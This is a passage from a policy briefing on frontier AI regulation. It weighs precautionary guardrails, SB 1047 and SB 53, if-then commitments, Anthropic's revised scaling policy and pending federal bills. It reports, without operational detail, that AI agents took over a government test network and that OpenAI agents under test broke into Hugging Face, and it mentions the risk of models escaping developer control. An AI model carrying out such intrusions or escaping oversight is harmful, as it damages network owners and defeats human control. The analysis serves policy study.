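|---|---|---|
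| Testing models before release | Testers' time and some delay | Yes, if the delay is short |
| Reporting serious incidents | Paperwork | Yes |
| A power to order safeguards in an emergency | Little while unused, but open to misuse | Yes, if it is narrow and expires |
| A pause in training or release | Lost time that nobody can give back | Only with further evidence |
| A ban on an ability | Lost products, including tools for defence | Only with further evidence |

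The case for emergency powers is that a warning is useless to someone who can't act on it. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of sudden change in natural systems, describes research concluding that even a skilful warning needs a decision-maker who can reduce or prevent the damage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly treats knowledge and the capacity to act as separate requirements. In the network example, a week before a model's release, AISI might find that it can defeat live defenders. If no one has the power to order a delay, that finding will be useless. The power should be limited to findings of that kind, last a few weeks unless the legislature renews it, and allow the developer to appeal to a court.

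A pause needs much more evidence, even though a government can lift it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that pausing the most advanced training costs an economy $100 billion a year. If the pause cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by a fifth, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance without a pause is above 50 per cent. If it prevents four out of five such losses, that chance must still be above 12.5 per cent. Someone who proposes a pause therefore has to show that the ability is close, that cheaper safeguards would fail, and that developers elsewhere would not carry on. A ban on an ability needs at least the same evidence.

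Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right. A hospital that separates its patient records from the rest of its network and tests its backups is safer from human criminals today, so the money is not wasted if AI progress stalls. Collingridge would have called this choice insensitive to error. It is a good first proposal for a sceptical committee.

### What "evidence-based" means, and who uses the phrase

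In 2024, the demand for evidence became a public dispute over a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to make and keep safety commitments. Several members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science, though he also said that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

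Casper and colleagues compare such demands with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They print three calls for more evidence with the subject removed and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from the letter about SB 1047.

In both industries, companies cast doubt on evidence that already existed. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public, the companies stressed the uncertainty and paid for research that would prolong it. In 1966 the American government required only a mild one-line warning on cigarette packs. A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Energy companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a report for the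 American Petroleum Institute said that carbon dioxide levels could rise by a quarter by 2000 and linked the increase to melting ice caps, but the institute's 1980 booklet on energy played down the danger.

These histories are persuasive, so a briefer should be careful about what they support. They strongly support disclosure, because the companies knew things that the public did not. They are a weaker argument for restricting AI before anyone has shown harm, because for the worst AI risks there may be no hidden proof to find. Similar wording is also not evidence of bad faith, because a scientist who thinks the evidence is thin will sound much like a lobbyist paid to say so.

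AI developers also behave differently. Bommasani and colleagues, who tell both stories at length, say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and note that many have called for transparency. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes the tobacco comparison too but concedes that some AI leaders publicise the dangers themselves. She offers the cynical explanation that they may want regulators to depend on them for guidance.

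Casper and colleagues direct some of their criticism at a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, whose first author, Rishi Bommasani, was later a lead writer of the California report. They call the article's milestones too vague to use and complain that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed company ties. (A note was later added that some authors had unlisted affiliations.) But the high standard of evidence in the sentence they quote applies only to "highly committal policy", which is close to their own view that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules.

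The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals that don't depend on which AI risks prove real. A government would set up an institute to study and test AI. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the risks both internally and through outsiders, and monitor the models after release. They would also document their security, computing use and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues also want more disclosure, independent assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. They count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, so they don't ask governments to wait until people have been harmed.

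Governments had room to adopt many more such rules. In February 2025, before California passed SB 53, Casper and colleagues found that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government institute. Bengio and colleagues later found that China, the EU and the United States had all begun to introduce rules that produce evidence, but that it was too early to know how useful they would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for more transparency and reporting by developers. Researchers wrote it, and they would benefit from the data, but the request is consistent with what both sides in the California dispute wanted.

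Casper and colleagues still differ from Bommasani and colleagues over cost and the burden of proof. Casper and colleagues consider the extra paperwork from a registration rule practically negligible compared with the risks. That is plausible for a form, but less so for a full outside assessment of every model. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about companies having to satisfy several governments at once, and accept that some information should go only to officials or approved auditors. They also want policymakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, but it becomes a reason for delay if a government refuses to require any measurement until somebody has shown how large the risk is. One technology investor quoted by Casper and colleagues came close to proposing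 this.

Voluntary disclosure will not fill the gap, partly because companies have a legal incentive not to document dangers. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court. An engineer who finds a flaw therefore has a reason not to record it. If every developer had to keep such records and a court could compare them, companies would gain less by leaving dangers unrecorded.

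Rules that produce evidence can also become a way to put off a decision. Tobacco companies supported research organisations that kept calling for more studies, and a government could similarly delay by collecting reports on AI for years. One remedy is to set a deadline for a decision. In the network example, a law could require developers to report every serious intrusion carried out with their models, and require the minister, after 12 months, either to propose further safeguards or to explain to the legislature why the reports do not justify them.

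## Weighing the case against precautionary guardrails

A minister who proposes further safeguards will face opponents, some of whom will have good arguments. The most disputed measures are *precautionary guardrails*, restrictions that a government imposes before anyone has shown that the harm they are meant to prevent occurs. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have been the first American state law of this kind for frontier models. People still make much the same arguments about the bill as they did in 2024, although the evidence is now very different.

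### What SB 1047 would have done

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as archived in AGORA, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so.

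From 2026, outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

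Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought these demands were modest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in common law, so nobody had to prove that a model was safe or prevent every harm. In a statement from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, a co-sponsor called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

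Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Critics said that the shutdown rule was technically infeasible and would stop developers from releasing open models. They overstated the shutdown problem, because the rule applied only to copies that the developer controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). But they had reason to worry about open models. The duty of reasonable care extended to modified versions, so a developer might have been responsible for changes that someone else made after downloading the model.

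Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This could make the public feel safer than it was. The message also objects that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. These objections and his call for evidence were Newsom's main reasons for the veto. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, so his message is a poor source for anyone who opposes all early rules.

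### When precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects to the precautionary principle, which underlies such rules. In its strong form, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this form "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

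In the network example, the strong principle forbids a company to release a model that can take over a network, since criminals might use it. It also forbids the company to withhold the model, since defenders might then miss weaknesses they could have repaired. The principle settles the matter only if one of these risks is left out.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. IELP Blog's *The Precautionary Principle* (2006) quotes both the weak and strong versions, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weak one sensible. But it doesn't specify what a government should do. Clarke, in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, concludes that weak versions differ little from weighing costs against benefits, so a minister who accepts one still needs something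 like the break-even sum.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who has to do the research. If firms carry the burden of proof, they must study a product's dangers before selling it. Medicines regulation works roughly this way without bringing drug approvals to a halt, but regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits outweigh them. The burden of proof is workable if a firm has to show that a product is worth its risks, but it would not be if the firm had to show that there were none.

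SB 1047 was much closer to the workable version, because it prohibited only unreasonable risk. A proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is closer to the strong principle. It would permanently ban "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* By Sunstein's argument, the sponsors must say what the ban would give up, but the argument is little use against a requirement to test. Both risks in the network example have also grown, given the results of 2026, because GPT-6 Astra is more dangerous when criminals use it, and more useful to defenders, than any model of 2024.

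### Benefits that nobody misses

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a general case against precaution in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone could show serious harm, because a government that plans around the worst outcome will also prevent the best one. Officials have a reason to be too slow, because the losses from delay are hard to see. If a medicines regulator approves a drug that kills people, their families will be on television, but if it delays a good drug by a year, the patients who die waiting seldom learn that it would have saved them.

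People whom a safeguard protects don't know it either, so invisibility doesn't favour one side. The choice should depend on the size of the two groups and whether a rule can help one without hurting the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would let defenders prevent 400 intrusions a month and let criminals carry out 100 more. Delaying it for everyone by two months would result in 600 more intrusions on balance than releasing it immediately. But if only defenders had the model during those two months, they would prevent 800 intrusions and criminals would gain nothing, which is 200 fewer intrusions than if everyone got it at once.

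Deciding who counts as a defender is difficult. A bank will count, but a school with one part-time technician probably won't. Models also leak, but the example still shows that the harm a delay does depends heavily on who has to wait.

Rules can also speed up a technology's adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two American examples. A law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce, and the number of registered drones rose quickly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. Thierer's argument is strongest against open-ended bans and licences, and weaker against a test with a deadline. OpenAI's own precautions delayed Astra by some weeks, which gives a rough idea of the delay such a test might cause.

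### Rules that miss their target and then stay

Newsom was right that SB 1047 could miss dangerous models, mainly because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to qualify. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the requirement rises to 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028, or slightly more with the bill's inflation adjustment. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so a cheaper model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. Mowshowitz presents this as a reassurance to small companies, since only a new law could bring them in.

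A mistaken rule can last for years. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), also published by the Knight institute, presents this history as a warning. But not every AI rule has lasted, and President Biden's compute threshold was in place for only about 15 months. An expiry date or a compulsory review is a reasonable answer to this objection, though a legislature can still renew a bad law.

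On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law addressed complaints about burden by dropping or softening most of the provisions developers had disliked. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it omitted the shutdown rule, the pre-training duties and the yearly audits, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. It also addressed the demand for evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

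SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's complaint about what the law targets, because it kept the compute threshold and only added a revenue test. The legislature admitted in the law that smaller developers might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might then have to legislate again (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, because the state department that reviews its definitions every year can only recommend changes to the legislature.

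Newsom therefore signed a law with the flaw he had listed first in his veto. The most charitable explanation is that a poorly targeted rule matters less when it requires only disclosure. If so, how precise a threshold must be depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it.

### Restricting the model or strengthening the target

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments put too much weight on models and too little on the places where harm happens. They give the example of a criminal who wants to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. He collects personal details from social media, picks his victims, asks a model to write a persuasive email to each, and uses the passwords he gets. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which a marketing firm might also make. A model strict enough to stop him would be useless to the firm. They conclude that the main defences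 should be email filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and trained staff, which work whichever model an attacker uses.

They call this approach resilience, and contrast it with "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to use licences or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They expect such limits to fail because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. A single leak could defeat the policy, and if only a few companies may build models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that depends on it. They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

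Policymakers who accept these arguments still have reason to act now. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI develops. Casper and colleagues support many of the same measures, though their sympathies are quite different.

Their email example is less convincing for a model that carries out an attack unaided. In the email case, only the criminal's own software connects the steps. A model that plans the whole intrusion connects them itself, so if it runs on the developer's computers, the developer has a chance to notice. The developer may still not know whether the customer owns the network, because companies hire people to break into their systems as a test, but it can ask for proof, which nobody is in a position to do with an open-weight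 model.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded a good deal in their later essay. Their argument that AI will change the economy gradually is no reassurance about attacks, because attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt the technology. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the American federal government does badly.

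They also suggest that a measure needs more justification if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. SB 1047 met the first two conditions but not the third, because it went through the legislature. The third condition is another reason to create a narrow emergency power by statute in advance, since a president or minister without one may resort to a decree.

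Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that good defences work. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every run, so strong controls may not be enough if nobody is watching them. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July, so a rule about how customers use AI would not have applied.

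Time may matter more than either result. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its weakest systems, and criminals will have a capable open-weight model in seven. The hospitals are exposed for 11 months. If restrictions delay the model by three months, the exposure falls to eight. The delay does little good if the hospitals don't use the time to replace those systems, and resilience work without the delay leaves them exposed for the full 11 months.

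### What a model adds

Some opponents of restrictions would judge a model only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for this in a 2024 paper on open models. An analyst first describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Without these steps, a frightening demonstration may show only information that anyone could have found in a library. California's expert group, which also favours the test, gives search engines as an example of what to compare a model with, in a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

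The test has been useful. In the trial with 153 novices, AI produced no clear improvement over the internet alone, and finding this required a comparison group. In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale that no person can match, and that defenders came to rely on them. But those tools don't go on to choose a way in, move through a network and recover from mistakes. An AI system that does all of this should be compared with a skilled intruder, who is scarce and expensive.

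The choice of baseline causes more trouble when two developers are about to release equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that the other's model will be available anyway, so by this reasoning neither release adds any risk, even though together they add all of it. The second developer to release always has the better excuse, so developers have an incentive to wait for a rival and then follow immediately.

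Both Californian texts avoid much of this problem through their definitions. They exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, but they limit which sources count. SB 1047 didn't count other covered models, and SB 53 doesn't count other foundation models, meaning general-purpose AI models of any size, so the comparison is with a world without those models. However, both exclusions concern information, and the danger in the network example comes mostly from work the model does, such as following a public manual for 20 hours without tiring, which gives nobody new information.

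### Losing the lead to China

A national law binds only the developers within its reach. The argument from competition is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the dangerous ability will arrive anyway, and a hostile government may have it first. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and makes a version of this argument. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

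The longer a measure takes, the more this objection counts against it. The open-weight models that AISI found to be four to seven months behind in July 2026 included the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. (China may have better closed models, so the true gap could be smaller.) The objection is weak against a four-week test before release, which would use up at most about a seventh to a quarter of that lead, and less if the developer kept training its next model in the meantime. It is serious against a six-month pause in training by one country, which would use up most or all of the lead.

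Some safeguards protect a country's lead in AI. A rival that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, and SB 1047 would have required developers to protect against well-resourced thieves. Someone who worries about China has a reason to support that part of the bill even if they dislike the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries face much pressure to neglect safety. They saw no sign in 2025 that competition had slowed regulation in either country, and American states considered 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. They also think that careless use of AI mostly hurts the country that allows it. They compare this to nuclear power, where accidents happen at home and no country gained by racing to build unsafe reactors. But they exclude cyberattacks on other countries from this argument, so it offers little reassurance about the network example.

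### Who gains from a warning

A large company can afford lawyers and testers that a new one cannot, so it may welcome rules that keep rivals out. This is a respectable economic argument, and it became something like presidential policy in September 2026. Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. On 14 September President Trump asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

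Trump's question can support either side. Company leaders don't usually ask for rules that would ruin them, so perhaps they expect to profit from these. But if the rules would bankrupt them, self-interest is a poor explanation for the request.

AI companies' positions on specific bills don't fit a simple plan to shut out competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who had a young AI company to promote, supported it. SB 1047 would have exempted almost every start-up, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for the largest firms. An expensive licence, however, does keep newcomers out. Legislators should check who would have to comply with a proposal before asking who supports it.

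If someone may have a motive for issuing a warning, that is mainly a reason for others to check it. As of 2024, AI developers had supplied most of the evidence on dangerous abilities. By December 2026, a British government body had watched two OpenAI models take over its test network, and Hugging Face had suffered a real intrusion. A briefer on network attacks therefore no longer has to rely on the word of a company that sells AI, though neither event shows that AI will destroy the world, which is the claim Trump was denying.

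### GPT-2 and the alarms that came to nothing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version using about $50,000 worth of computing. Sceptics have since cited GPT-2 as proof that AI companies raise false alarms.

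OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was at best premature. OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and its caution may have prevented some, but nobody can point to an example. The warning has held up better as one about where the technology was heading. Criminals now use AI for impersonation and fraud, although with far more capable models than GPT-2.

Acting several years too early matters less when a company staggers a release than when a legislature passes a law. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, if it was a mistake, made researchers wait nine months. A law written in 2019 to restrict models of GPT-2's size would today cover models that run on a phone. This is a reason to prefer measures that can be dropped if the danger doesn't appear.

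A government also has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. If responding to a false alarm costs $50 million and responding to a genuine one prevents $10 billion of damage, the policy breaks even at 200 false alarms for every genuine one. This calculation leaves out the loss of credibility, since officials who have responded to 20 false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Briefers can limit that loss by publishing what they expect and by when, and by admitting when they were wrong. Some forecasts are wrong because they are too low, as AISI's was for its hardest network test.

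### What would change each side's mind

Only two of these objections could defeat every early measure aimed at AI. The first is that the models add no danger. The second is that governments are so easily captured by large companies, or so bad at choosing rules, that any law will do more harm than good. The tests and intrusions of 2026 have made the first objection very hard to defend for network attacks, though it is still arguable for novices trying to make biological weapons. The second would also rule out most of the laws people already rely on for medicines and aircraft. The remaining objections count against only some measures.

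| Objection | Counts most against | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction has risks too | Permanent bans | Defenders who lose access suffer more intrusions | Defenders do as well with restricted access |
| Delay costs benefits | Slow licensing | Long queues for tests | Tests that finish within weeks |
| Rules miss their target | Detailed thresholds in statute | Serious harm from models outside the rule | Regular revisions that keep pace |
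| Defences matter more | Limits on who may have a model | Security teams keep stopping the newest models | The newest models beat live teams |
| The model adds little | Restrictions on a single model | Novices do no better with it than without it | Novices complete attacks that they could not before |
| China gains | A pause by one country | Chinese developers overtake during a delay | China adopts similar limits |
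| Warnings serve incumbents | Costly licences | Small firms leave the market | Large firms bear most of the cost |

If open models comparable to Astra arrive during 2027, as Peter Haigh expects, their release will be a large, unplanned test of the competing claims about models and defences. Those who favour restrictions should expect a clear rise in serious intrusions within a year or so, especially by people with little skill. If well-reported figures show no such rise, they should be less confident. If attacks rise sharply on hospitals and councils but not on well-defended companies, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right about where to spend money, and their opponents about the danger of releasing the models.

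The result will be hard to interpret without preparation. Some victims never notice an intrusion and others conceal it, and a year with few recorded intrusions might mean only that defenders had used the same models first. A government that wants to learn from 2027 needs to start counting serious intrusions now, recording who carried them out and with what tools, so that it can compare the figures from before and after the release.

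## Writing the threshold into a commitment or a law

A government that writes down its response in advance will act faster if serious intrusions do rise in 2027 or a new model beats a live security team. A *trigger* is the event or finding that sets off a duty under a commitment or a law. AI companies wrote the first triggers for frontier models into their own voluntary policies, and legislators have since borrowed many of the same ideas.

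### The parts of an if-then commitment

In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky works through a commitment that starts with an ability, which he calls a tripwire. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person advice that would give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a "substantial" chance might be more than 10 per cent. Without such figures, two testers could agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

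The commitment also needs a test. Tests that are practical to run are easier than the real task, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by applying the duty once results suggest that a model is getting near the tripwire.

He defines the safeguards by their results. They must reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous help and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. Specialists can try to get around the protections and approve them only if the attempt fails. The developer can then use the cheapest method that works, but someone has to decide how long the specialists should keep trying.

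Somebody also has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Under the company policies of 2024, each company made that declaration itself, sometimes with its board involved and with a promise of outside audits.

Finally, if the safeguards are not ready in time, Karnofsky's developer must not release or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear. A commitment that leaves this out lets a developer carry on after missing its own deadline.

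For the network example, a government might fill in the parts like this. The figures are invented.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model can take over a company network unaided while a security team defends it |
| Test | 20 attempts on a range run by AISI, with the model's safeguards off; two successes are enough |
| Safeguard | Only verified users can reach the hacking skills, and specialists fail to get around this in four weeks |
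| Who decides | AISI reports the result, and the minister confirms it within seven days |
| If the safeguard is not ready | No release, and internal use only on isolated computers, for 60 days unless the minister renews the order |

Karnofsky presented this structure as a compromise for people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive. A commitment also helps a developer plan, because a company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years knows what security staff to hire now. For open-weight models, a commitment shifts the debate from whether they are good or bad to which abilities should rule out an open release.

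The compromise only postpones the burden of safeguards, though. A company gives up little by signing while the ability looks distant, and has a reason to reopen the deal when it gets close. Karnofsky expected this kind of trouble. He wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulators should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than developers would write for themselves. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early to require particular commitments by law, but that tested ones might be ready for regulators in about two years, which would be now.

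He also warned that if-then commitments don't suit harm that builds up from many small incidents.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer implies that the company will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. This is the best-known retreat from an if-then commitment. Karnofsky had explained such commitments to governments, and according to Williams and Freund he also led the rewrite.

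Anthropic blamed a combination of test results too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security strong enough to stop the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

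The new policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It now only recommends that the industry protect against theft by governments and, at certain thresholds, make a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

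Version 3.0 also dropped the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. It contained no specific trigger for Anthropic to act once a model could take over a defended network.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have been costly. They don't expect the same effect from a published report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high but justifies the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies and skip the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out in the reports, and it has to show them to an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

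Williams and Freund partly defend Anthropic by arguing that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky's primer had recommended escape clauses of this kind. By 2026, Williams and Freund argue, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the escape clause would have given the company an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the honest explanation and point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

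This is a reasonable defence of one company's choice, but it is also a good argument for legislation. If a law makes every large developer pause at the same point, none of them falls behind a domestic rival by pausing. Williams and Freund therefore criticise Anthropic for pushing less hard for regulation than its own reasoning required.

### What sets off a legal duty

Some laws make a company's own policy binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would do the same nationally.

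A developer can still rewrite its framework under such a law. The FRONTIER Act would give it 30 days to publish a justification for any significant change, so a company could drop a promise to pause if it published its reasons. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and its voluntary policy can include commitments that regulators cannot enforce. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by letting the government set minimum requirements. It would also make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

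The other possibility is for the legislature to write the trigger itself. The table compares the main laws and bills.

| Rule and status | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Training above 10^25 operations, or a serious incident | The developer assesses; the European Commission enforces | Testing, safeguards and reports; the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Both |
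| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Release of a new model, or a critical safety incident | The developer | Public disclosure; an incident report within 15 days | Disclosure before, most incident reports after |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | The developer | Public disclosure; an incident report within 72 hours | Disclosure before, most incident reports after |
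| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (introduced September 2025) | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Department of Energy | No release unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme | Before |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | A critical safety incident, or an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer reports; the Commerce Secretary can issue orders | A report within 72 hours; suspension or restriction of the model | Both |
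| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | A foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge can halt the model's release or use | Before, but late |

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define in advance which levels of risk they will not accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay below those levels. This is close to Karnofsky's structure, except that a regulator can question the developer's judgment that the risks are acceptable.

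New York nearly adopted a trigger of its own. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of some dangerous models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final law leaves out the ban and is much closer to SB 53. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, the shortest in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS. California's deadline is 15 days, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

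Neither federal bill had become law by the autumn of 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had not passed any AI law. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill, but had not published its text when Semafor wrote about it in September.

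The FRONTIER Act applies its basic duties to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If smaller models become dangerous, as the evidence on training compute suggests they might, Congress would have to amend the law to include them.

### The bar in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic began showing members of Congress its own draft bill in the autumn of 2026, and Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. Under the draft, as CNA summarised it, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

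These figures closely resemble those in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident and excludes falls in share prices. Suppose criminals use one model for 200 separate intrusions, each destroying $20 million of property. The total is $4 billion, but if each intrusion counts as its own incident, none comes near the threshold. Karnofsky's warning about small incidents therefore applies to a good deal of ordinary cybercrime, including some that a more capable model would make much worse.

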